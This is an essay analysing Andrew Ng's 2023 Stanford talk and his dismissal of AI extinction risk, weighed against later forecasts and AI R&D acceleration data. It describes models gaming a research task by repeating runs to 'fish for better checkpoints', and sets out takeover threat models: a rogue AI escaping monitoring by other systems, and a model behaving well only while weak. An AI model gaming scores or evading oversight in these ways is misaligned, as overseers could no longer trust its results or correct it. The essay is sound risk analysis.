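# Andrew Ng's 2023 Stanford talk "Opportunities in AI" and what it said about AI risk

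## The talk and its picture of AI as a general-purpose technology

*Opportunities in AI* is a 37-minute talk about the business prospects of artificial intelligence. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of several AI companies, gave it on 26 July 2023 in the CEMEX Auditorium at Stanford University. The Graduate School of Business hosted the talk, and the video went online on 29 August. Most of the talk is advice on what to build with AI and how. In the last few minutes, Ng discussed the dangers. He took bias and lost jobs seriously, dismissed the fear of human extinction, and said he wanted AI to go as fast as possible.

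Ng started and led Google Brain, the team that helped Google adopt modern AI, and later became chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He is also probably the field's best-known teacher. According to the *Courses* page of his website, his 2011 online course enrolled over 100,000 people. He co-founded the course platform Coursera a year later and the teaching company DeepLearning.AI in 2017. By the time of the talk he was running AI Fund, a venture studio that starts companies itself and recruits chief executives to lead them. He therefore had a financial interest in the case he made at Stanford, and he was open about it, spending a good part of the talk on how AI Fund founds startups.

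Online viewers liked Ng's *Opportunities in AI*. A mirror copy listed 1.8 million plays about a year after publication, and most of the comments beside the video are thanks from former students. One commenter supported a pause in training large models but still trusted Ng's judgment.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, had proposed that pause on 22 March 2023 in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. They said they were not calling for a halt to AI development in general. The letter has 31,810 signatures. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023) urging the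 world to give the danger of AI wiping out humanity the same kind of priority as nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Ng's view predates both documents. In a talk at the same business school six years before the 2023 one, he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Lynch, 2017). He named lost jobs as the real problem then too.

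The July talk is easy to confuse with one Ng gave that autumn at a Stanford seminar for student entrepreneurs. The transcript of Ng's *The Near Future of AI [Entire Talk]* (2023) is dated 25 October. He gave a ten-minute version of the July slides and then took questions. When the host, Ravi Belani, asked why he had not signed the pause letter, Ng gave reasons he had not given in July for doubting that AI would cause human extinction.

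### From electricity to the next word

Ng opened the July talk with a slogan he had used for years, that AI is the new electricity. The slogan compares their breadth of use. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, useful for many different tasks across the economy. In his 2017 talk, *AI is the New Electricity*, Ng described how electric power had changed transport, manufacturing, farming (through refrigeration) and medicine, and he expected AI to spread in the same way. He had trouble naming a major industry that AI would not change, and his best candidate was hairdressing.

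A general-purpose technology creates value slowly because someone has to find and build each use. Ng's letter *Catching AI's Next Wave* (spring 2023) lists possible uses, including educational coaching, cooking lessons and special effects. His view of AI as a general-purpose technology is also why he prefers to regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone.

Ng described AI as a collection of tools and spent the July talk on two of them. The older is supervised learning, in which engineers train a system on examples labeled with the right answer until it can turn a new input A into an output B. Such a system can label an email as spam or not spam, estimate how much fuel a ship will burn on a planned route, or check a photograph of a newly made phone for scratches on the screen. The most lucrative application Ng had ever worked on was probably online advertising, where the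 system estimates whether a user will click on an ad.

Ng said this worked so well because of scale. Small models improved with more data for a while and then levelled off, but very large models running on powerful chips kept improving. That was why he had set Google Brain the task of building very large neural networks and feeding them a lot of data.

Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to a written prompt, sounds like a different kind of thing. Ng's explanation was that, for text at least, the core of it is the same A-to-B mapping. He took a sentence of the sort one finds on the internet, about a bagel with cream cheese and lox, and cut it into training examples:

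| Input A | Output B |
|---|---|
| My favorite food is a | bagel |
| My favorite food is a bagel | with |
| My favorite food is a bagel with | cream |

Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the next word on the page. Training on hundreds of billions of words, or more than a trillion for the largest models of 2023, produces a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The pick is partly random, so Ng's example prompt, "I love eating", might continue with bagels and cream cheese or with "my mother's meatloaf".

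Ng mentioned two things he was leaving out. The models predict tokens, which are often pieces of words, and developers then tune them further with human feedback so that the answers are more helpful and less harmful. At the October seminar Ng said that large language models combine supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, which is closer to how most researchers would put it. (They usually call next-word prediction "self-supervised", since the labels come free with the text.)

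Ng's A-to-B description is sound, but it can easily mislead, because a simple training task turned out to be a poor guide to what the trained system could do. In 2017 he had used the same description to show how limited AI was. He said that people can do far more than map inputs to responses and that AI mostly could not. Six years later, a system trained on a mapping of that form, with the next word as its output, could hold a conversation and write working code.

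### Ten minutes instead of six months

The talk's main practical example is a small program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Ng said that a team using the old method spends about a month collecting a few thousand labelled reviews (for example, "servers are slow" is negative), perhaps three months training and tuning a model, and perhaps three more getting it to run reliably on a cloud service. He put the realistic total for a commercial-grade system at 6 to 12 months. With a language model, a developer can write an instruction in minutes or hours and deploy it in hours or days. He said certain applications that used to take his teams six months or a year could now take many teams about a week.

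On stage, Ng then wrote a few lines of Python that loaded OpenAI's tools and told the model to classify a piece of text as positive or negative. His test sentence was about having a fantastic time at the business school, and the program correctly labeled it positive. He said developers anywhere could build such a program in perhaps ten minutes.

One cheerful sentence is not enough to test accuracy, and the comparison slightly favors the new method, because the 6 to 12 months of work produced a system that engineers had tuned and checked under load, while the ten minutes produced only a prototype. But quick prototypes were a large part of what excited Ng. In October he described teams that had stopped studying which of ten features to build and instead built all ten, shipped them and kept the ones people used. He made an exception for anything that could cause harm.

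### The forecast drawn as circles

Ng showed the value of each kind of AI as a circle, with a lighter ring around it for the growth he expected over three years. Supervised learning had by far the biggest circle. Ng said it could be worth more than $100 billion a year to a single company like Google, and that it might double. He expected generative AI, which was much smaller, to "much more than double" because developers, venture capitalists and large companies were all entering the field. He gave no figure for its value in 2023 or three years later.

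The three years ran out in July 2026. Ng's newsletter, The Batch (2023), put OpenAI's revenue at $28 million in 2022 and said the company was reportedly on track for $1 billion in 2023. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year by August 2026, and its rival Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion. It also cited an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year.

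These are run rates, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, and the two companies count them differently. Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that Anthropic books the full price a customer pays through a cloud provider, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales. Because of this difference, OpenAI's figure was reported as $70 billion in September and corrected to $50 billion in October. Ng's forecast holds despite the correction, but it was so loose that it was hard to get wrong. He had predicted growth of more than twofold, and OpenAI alone grew about fortyfold.

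Supervised learning is harder to check because no company reports what it earns from it. Advertising is the obvious stand-in because it was Ng's leading example. Google's advertising revenue was $81.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from a year earlier, according to PPC Land (2026). In the same quarter of 2025 it was $71.3 billion, up 10.4%, according to The Star's *Google's advertising revenue grows as AI reshapes search results* (2025). Together, these increases amount to about 26% over two years. To have doubled in three years, the business would have needed to grow by nearly 60% in the first year, which is not believable for a company that grew 10 to 14% a year afterwards.

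Meta came much closer to doubling. Its revenue, nearly all from advertising, rose from $39.1 billion in the second quarter of 2024 to $47.5 billion a year later (Meta, 2025) and $60.8 billion the year after that (Meta, 2026). That is a 56% rise in two years, and revenue would have doubled over three years if it had also risen about 29% in the year before. So "may double" looks too high for Google and about right for Meta. The accounts do not show how much of either company's growth came from better click prediction and how much came from more users or higher prices.

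In October, Ng said more specifically that if growth continued, generative AI might "start to approach" supervised learning in value in six years. After only three, the estimated $200 billion for generative AI was a little over a third of Google and Meta's combined annualized advertising revenue (about $564 billion, using PPC Land's report (2026) of $59.4 billion in quarterly ad sales at Meta). This comparison is rough because advertisers would spend something without click prediction, and supervised learning also earns money well outside advertising. Some revenue could also count toward either category, such as revenue from a review classifier that uses a language model to do a supervised-learning job. Still, if Ng was wrong about generative AI, he underestimated it.

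### Who would earn the money

Ng divided the industry into layers: chips at the bottom, then cloud infrastructure, then tools for developers (where he put OpenAI), and applications on top. He mostly avoided the bottom two, which need enormous capital and produce few winners, and he thought the tools layer "hypercompetitive". He preferred to work on applications. He argued that this layer has to be more successful than the tools layer, because toolmakers can prosper only if the companies using their tools earn enough to pay them.

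Ng also thought that AI applications had fewer rivals, since few teams know both AI and an industry such as shipping. His example from AI Fund was Bearing AI, which advises ships on their routes. He credited it with fuel savings of about 10%, or around $450,000 per ship per year. He expected tens of thousands of smaller projects, worth perhaps $5 million each, to become practical as tools got easier to use, such as a pizza maker's system for checking that the cheese was spread evenly. He cited Lensa, an app that turned selfies into fantasy portraits, as a warning. Its revenue rose sharply in late 2022 and then collapsed, because it was a thin layer on somebody else's model and anyone could copy it.

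The money has not clearly gone where Ng expected. According to figures that You and Bye collected, OpenAI and Anthropic alone account for about half of the generative AI market. But both companies now sell applications as well as access to their models, and Ng's diagram put these in separate layers, which weakens the evidence against him. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, which are applications, drove much of the 2026 growth.

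### Risk in the last seventh of the talk

Ng reached risk and social impact just before wrapping up, with "just a few slides" to go. The passage takes up roughly the last seventh of the transcript, or about five minutes. When he summarised the talk for readers of The Batch on 13 September 2023, he covered general-purpose technologies, the layers and AI Fund's recipe, and left the risk passage out. In order, these are the claims Ng made in it:

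- AI Fund works only on projects that move humanity forward, and has dropped financially sound ones on ethical grounds.
- AI systems have real problems with bias, fairness and accuracy, though they were already better than six months before.
- Disruption to jobs is one of the biggest risks, and this time higher-paid work is more exposed.
- Society has an obligation to look after people whose livelihoods AI disrupts.
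- Artificial general intelligence, AI that can do anything a human can, is decades away, maybe 30 to 50 years or longer.
- AI creates no meaningful extinction risk that he can see.
- People have long experience of steering corporations and nation states, which are more powerful than any individual, and can steer AI too.
- A hard takeoff, in which AI goes overnight from working poorly to superintelligence, is not realistic, so there will be time to manage it.
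- More intelligence in the world would help against the real extinction risks, among which he counted pandemics, climate change and asteroids.
- For humanity to thrive over the next thousand years, AI should therefore go as fast as possible.

Ng supported only his claim about jobs with research, using a chart by authors at the University of Pennsylvania and OpenAI. He based his other claims on his own judgment and on analogy.

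## The claims about pace: AGI decades away and no sudden leap

Ng expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in "maybe 30 to 50 years, maybe even longer", which means between 2053 and 2073, or later. He hoped to live to see it.

His date was somewhat later than the typical expert's. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026) cites a study by AI Impacts and the universities of Oxford and Bonn in which AI experts gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 10% chance that they could by 2027. The researchers published the study in October 2025 but collected the answers in late 2023, a few months after the talk.

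Ng gave two reasons for doubting that AGI was near. One was that every big wave of progress in AI brings hype about AGI. This happened when deep learning started to work well, about ten years before the talk, and again with generative AI.

That history is a good reason to discount excited predictions, but it doesn't show when AGI will arrive. People in 2013 who expected AGI soon were wrong, but their error is equally consistent with AGI arriving in 2030 or in 2130. The hype also came in waves because the progress did, and the second wave started from much more capable systems than the first.

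His other reason was that biological and digital intelligence have developed along very different paths. He said large language models were already smarter than any of us in some ways and "much dumber" in others, so it was a "funny comparison" to demand that they do everything a human can.

This point has held up, but it shows only that AGI is an awkward measure of progress. If abilities develop unevenly, the date of AGI depends on whichever ability comes last, and by then the system may have been far better than people at many other things for years. An AI that could break into power grids or run a research lab, but could not learn to drive a truck, would fall short of AGI by Ng's definition. It could still be dangerous and transform the economy. So a person can accept Ng's forecast and still expect enormous changes this decade.

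### Overnight, in a few years, or over decades

Ng also rejected the idea of a hard takeoff, an overnight jump to superintelligence. He said that technology develops gradually and that this leaves "plenty of time" to oversee AI and keep it safe.

He was probably right about overnight, since training a large model alone takes weeks or months. But there is a lot of room between one night and several decades. Suppose AI went from useful assistant to superintelligence in three years. Nothing would happen overnight, yet a government that began drafting a law at the start might see it take effect after the change was over. Over thirty years, by contrast, engineers could make their mistakes on weak systems and learn from them. Ruling out the overnight case doesn't help anyone choose between three years and thirty, and Ng needed thirty, or something like it. (In the same talk he called three years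 "a very short time horizon" for the growth of AI businesses.)

Many people who worry about a fast takeoff have the middle case in mind. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It goes from AI that does all of a company's coding to superintelligence in one year, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) explain in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The mechanism usually proposed for a sudden leap is a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. How much progress speeds up depends on the strength of the loop. At the old pace, five equal steps of progress that each take a year would take 60 months. If each step makes research 10% faster, the five take about 50 months, and if each step doubles the speed, they take about 23. Real research also tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, which weakens the loop.

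Ng gave no reason to expect slow progress beyond the general remark that technology develops gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the fuller argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, as Ng does, and count electricity as "normal" even though it transformed the world. Their argument depends on separating three stages, which Narayanan's accompanying slides illustrate. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion, the slow stage, is when people and organizations adopt the product and reorganize their work around it.

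Narayanan and Kapoor argue that where mistakes have serious consequences, diffusion runs decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit its speed. They also think benchmark scores are a poor measure of usefulness at work. In their newsletter post "AGI is not a milestone", they added that no threshold of capability would bring sudden effects.

This argument defends Ng's optimism better than the one he gave, because it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. A laboratory could build AGI in 2028 and hospitals might still take twenty years to reorganize around it. The argument is weakest for AI companies themselves, which can adopt their own tools the day they work, with no customers to persuade and few regulators to satisfy. Slow diffusion elsewhere therefore does little to slow the feedback loop. A criminal with a hacking tool doesn't have to wait for the rest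 of the economy either. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

A slow transition might not be safe either. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden jump in AI and without any AI trying to seize power. They start from the premise that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that economies and governments depend on human work, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labor.

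If AI takes over the work, the second reason disappears and the first gets weaker. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to companies that don't. Wages shrink as a share of income, and consumers lose influence as a result. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The economic harm also spreads to politics, since companies that grew rich by replacing workers can spend the money lobbying against laws that would protect those workers. In the milder version, people stay wealthy but decide very little. In the harsher one, they can no longer afford land and energy, because AI systems can use them more profitably.

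Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives rather than measurements, and their argument requires AI that eventually outperforms people at nearly every kind of work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is compatible with Ng's dates because it does not require such AI to arrive soon. But it weakens his step from "gradual" to "plenty of time", because time helps only as long as people keep both the power and the motive to use it.

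### What Ng and the forecasters expected in 2026

Ng has not changed his forecast much, but he has become more insistent about how AGI is defined. At the October 2023 seminar, he called the singularity, the supposed point where technology outruns human understanding, one of those "hypey things". He also complained that anyone could pick a trivial definition of consciousness, build a robot to meet it and make headlines. In January 2026 he made the same complaint about AGI. Ng (2026) wrote in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that companies promising AGI within a few quarters usually had a much lower bar in mind. He thought the hype was misleading students about what to study and executives about what to fund, and might inflate an investment bubble.

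His remedy was a new version of the Turing Test. In the original, a computer passes if a judge chatting with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Ng noted that programs in a real competition had fooled judges partly by imitating typing errors. His "Turing-AGI Test" measures work instead:

1. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom.
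2. A judge designs a work assignment lasting several days and keeps it secret beforehand. The subject might train as a call-center operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way.
3. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human.

The test's secrecy is an improvement on published benchmarks, which developers can tune their models to, if only indirectly. But the test is easier to meet than Ng's definition of AGI, which is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In an interview the next month, his examples of such tasks were writing a PhD thesis and learning to drive a truck. An AI could pass the test, which takes place entirely on a computer, without ever learning to drive. Ng also doesn't specify how many judges or occupations the test would need, and doing well for a week in a single job, such as call center work, would not prove much about generality.

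Fast Company conducted that interview and published it as *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). PYMNTS quoted Ng as saying that AI was "closer than before, yet many decades away" from matching human intelligence. He had also said "decades" in 2023, so two and a half years of rapid progress had apparently not shortened his estimate much.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects something very different. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made forecasts for two milestones:

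| Milestone | Meaning | Forecast, barring a deliberate slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The superhuman researcher is narrower than Ng's AGI. A system could be the best AI researcher in the world and still be unable to do many things people can, so its arrival would not prove him wrong. But AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is close to his own definition, and the two sides disagree about it. Ng can't attribute that disagreement to companies using a looser definition of AGI.

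The group's forecasts have missed in both directions, which is a reason for caution. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues were trying to explain an acceleration that their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. Their simpler extrapolations now point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but forecasts that moved this far in three months could move back.

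Others also changed their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many skeptics remain.

### How fast AI is improving

Most of this movement followed a single investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on performance, computing power and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current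 acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from growing over the next year.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the rate of improvement from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which is consistent with AI accounting for 80% of the extra 0.9, or roughly 0.7. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

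The estimate is less certain than it looks in these calculations. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the estimate. The estimate also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is far more relevant to the feedback loop than to Ng's broad definition.

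The skeptics' best recent evidence is an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The group asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gains after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by reusing older ideas. Fable's technique did not work. Both models repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

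Newer models failed to match the human paper, even though they had probably seen it in training. This was only one research problem, and Owen and Bye add that progress has been "exceptionally fast". Their result is compatible with METR's, because METR was measuring the whole company, including its people, and an AI that cannot run a research project alone can still save researchers a lot of time.

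Google DeepMind has given two accounts of how much AI contributes to its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was taking over some parts of the work, with people still involved. In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the recent Gemini 4 models. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people. Both statements may be true, since AI can contribute a lot to a model without changing the overall pace of progress. The October report deserves more weight on the question of pace because it rests on a formal assessment, while the interview came during a run of product launches.

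The change is much easier to see on some narrow tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best models won more than nine in ten runs of Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game, at its basic setting. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to beat it. But a game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the result has little bearing on Ng's broad definition of AGI.

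Ordinary office work is a better guide to that, and to whether an AI would pass the Turing-AGI Test. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether they could replace its staff. Mantell and Stewart reported that the answer was "not yet." Epoch then tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Ng's two-paths argument would lead one to expect this kind of unevenness, in which AI wins at a hard game but falls short at office work.

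No AI yet meets Ng's definition, and nobody can rule out his dates. But a wait of 30 to 50 years now requires either a sharp slowdown in progress or some human ability that AI can't match for decades, and Ng has not said which he expects. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI progress is getting harder to measure.

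## The claims about control: why Ng saw no extinction risk

On 7 June 2023, seven weeks before the talk, Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter in his newsletter, that he couldn't see how AI might wipe out humanity. He also said that he respected Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had just signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, and that he felt a duty to make sure he understood the danger. He promised to consult people who believed in it and report back.

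Hinton was one of the people he talked to. According to Analytics India Magazine, they discussed the need for AI researchers to reach a consensus, as climate scientists had on climate change. Ng didn't mention these conversations in the July talk, where he gave two main arguments for dismissing the risk.

### Steering things stronger than ourselves

The first argument was an answer to people who worry that nobody could control an AI more powerful than any human:

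1. Corporations and nation states are far more powerful than any single person.
2. People have a lot of experience steering them, and for the most part they benefit humanity.
3. So people can steer a powerful AI too.

This does answer one simple worry. A thing can be much stronger than any of us and still be under control.

The second premise is generous, though, because states fought two world wars and nine of them now have nuclear weapons. Ng himself gave a corporate example in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a US Senate forum in December 2023. For years YouTube tuned its recommendations to keep people watching, and most of its employees didn't know that this spread hateful content.

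The bigger problem is the comparison of AI to corporations and states, which can't act without the cooperation of the people in them. A president who orders a massacre needs soldiers to carry it out, and a company that hides a defect needs its engineers to keep quiet, and sometimes they refuse. In the same statement, Ng credited whistleblowers with exposing many of the problems of social media. Institutions also move at human speed, so courts and voters have some chance to respond. A large group of AI agents might include none that objected, and it might finish its work before regulators could respond.

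For now AI depends on people too, because people run the power stations and chip factories. This safeguard would weaken as machines took over the work, as Kulveit and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Some methods that restrain institutions might also work on AI, such as outside audits or using one AI system to monitor another.

### Pandemics, climate change and asteroids

Ng's other argument was that AI would make humanity safer:

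1. The real extinction risks include pandemics, climate change and, at much lower odds, an asteroid.
2. More intelligence in the world, including artificial intelligence, would help to deal with them.
3. AI adds no meaningful extinction risk of its own.
4. So, for humanity to survive and thrive for the next thousand years, AI should go "as fast as possible".

The third premise carries the argument. Speed makes humanity safer only if the risk that AI removes is larger than the risk it adds, so the two need comparing, and Ng gave no figures for the other dangers. The philosopher Toby Ord had published some in his book *The Precipice* (2020). His estimates cover any permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, which includes extinction:

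| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI that doesn't share human aims | 1 in 10 |

The first three add up to about 1 in 900. If AI eliminated all three, its own risk would still have to be below 1 in 900 to leave humanity safer. Fortune reports that Hinton sees a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humans once superintelligence exists, which is far too high for the case for speed to hold. In his Senate statement, Ng gave a figure of 1 in 10 million for the scenario he considered most closely, which is low enough to support that case easily.

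"As fast as possible" is also a claim about timing. If Ord's 1 in 900 is spread evenly over the century, a year's delay exposes humanity to about one extra chance in 90,000. The delay would then be worth it, on extinction grounds, if it cut the risk from AI by more than about a thousandth of a percentage point. Someone who accepts Ng's estimate will think that impossible, because there is so little risk to cut. Someone who accepts Hinton's will think it a bargain. (Delay has other costs. Ng's June letter mentions better healthcare and safer cars, and people would die waiting for them. That is a strong reason to want AI soon, but humanity as a whole would survive the wait.)

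Engineered pandemics complicate the comparison because AI might speed up vaccine development but might also help someone make a pathogen. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*).

Ng answers that following advice is harder than getting it. He told the Senate forum that ChatGPT can tell anyone how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one is still very hard. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to think that making a bioweapon would be hard even with AI. He made the same point in *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* (The Batch, September 2026), where he named lab work and manufacturing as the bottleneck. This is a good argument about amateurs, but it is weaker for a group that already has a laboratory and lacks expertise.

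He also proposed an early warning sign. Drug companies would be producing cures quickly and cheaply before terrorists could use AI to make dangerous organisms. But the warning could come late, because a cure has to be safe and effective, and a company has to prove this in trials that take years. A weapon has to meet neither requirement.

### Vague scenarios and safe aircraft

Ng reported back in October 2023, in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* and at the Stanford seminar. The people he consulted had described two kinds of scenario. In one, a bad actor uses AI to create a bioweapon. In the other, AI unintentionally drives humans extinct, much as humans have done to other species. He found both "frustratingly vague" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He said he couldn't prove they wouldn't happen, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth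 won't bring space aliens to kill us.

Ng was right to ask for details, since a vague prediction is hard to test. But a vague prediction can still be correct. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

Hardly anyone needs proof of a negative. A drug company can't prove that a new pill will never kill anybody, but regulators still expect evidence that the danger is small. According to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton has made this comparison to US lawmakers. The comparison with aliens is also poor, because nobody is trying to build aliens. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, made a similar objection to Ng's earlier joke about overpopulation on Mars. He said a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what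 people would breathe there.

A related charge is that worrying about AI is a Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio (2024) rejects this, along with the arguments that AGI is far off and that existing laws are enough, and points to how fast AI is progressing. The charge might hold if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10 million, but at 10% the worry is ordinary caution, since most people would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

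At the October seminar, Ng compared AI to aircraft. He said that nobody fully controls an airplane, since winds blow it about and pilots make mistakes. Early planes killed many people, but engineers learned from the crashes, built better aircraft and wrote rules for flying them, and today most of us board without fear. He expected AI to become safer in the same way.

That is a fair description of how most technology becomes safe, and it probably fits most of AI's failures, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Learning from accidents protects against extinction only if smaller accidents come first, are similar enough to teach engineers how to prevent it, and leave enough time for repairs. All of this was true of aircraft disasters. An AI that behaved well whenever it was weak enough to be stopped would not cause the smaller accidents that engineers need as a warning.

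### One in ten million

The Senate statement contains Ng's most careful argument. He wanted experts to replace opinions about catastrophe with Fermi estimates, which list the steps a disaster requires, assign a probability to each and multiply the probabilities. He distrusted opinions because people tend to overestimate very small risks, especially when they can picture the disaster. Hinton has similar doubts about the numbers. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* he gives a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years but calls such figures "just gut feelings".

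Ng's worked example was an AI takeover that kills everyone within the next hundred years. The last column shows what happens with less comfortable guesses:

| Step | Ng's estimate | Higher guess |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | 0.1% | 5% |
| Other leading AI systems fail to spot it and stop it | 1% | 20% |
| The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone | 1% | 10% |
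| All three | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |

At Ng's rate, humanity could expect to last about a billion years before this particular disaster. He gave each of his three numbers as an upper limit. He also called the calculation hypothetical, said some of its assumptions were debatable, and left out other scenarios, such as people using AI to make a pathogen. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the figure but presents it as Ng's odds of AI causing human extinction in general.

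The higher numbers are guesses too, but none of them looks absurd, and together they make the answer 10,000 times larger. When a calculation is this sensitive to its inputs, the result depends mostly on the opinions behind them.

Ng's first number is also lower than it looks because it covers every leading system for a century. If companies released ten such models a year, a total risk of 0.1% spread across 1,000 models would give each about a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong.

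Then there is the multiplication. It works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

P(all three) = P(rogue) × P(not stopped, given rogue) × P(able to kill everyone, given both)

These steps are unlikely to be independent. Companies train their models in similar ways and on similar data, so a flaw that turns one model rogue may well exist in the models that are supposed to catch it. And an AI that has defeated every other leading system is probably much more capable than average, which makes the last step easier. Suppose Ng is right about the first step, but the chance that nobody then stops the system is 50%, and the chance that it can then kill everyone is 10%. The total is 1 in 20,000, or 500 times his figure.

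Nobody knows the probabilities for sure, so Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommends averaging the product over the whole range of values that experts consider plausible. If a reader is 90% sure that Ng's 1 in 10 million is right and gives a 10% chance to the 1 in 1,000, the average is about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that Ng is wrong. To believe the risk is 1 in 10 million, a person has to be extraordinarily sure of the reasoning as well as the numbers.

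Ng's method is still better than comparing gut feelings, because it lets people see where they disagree. A critic can point to the 1% for "other systems fail to stop it" and explain why that number is wrong, which nobody can do with a single overall estimate such as 20%.

### Who gains from the fear

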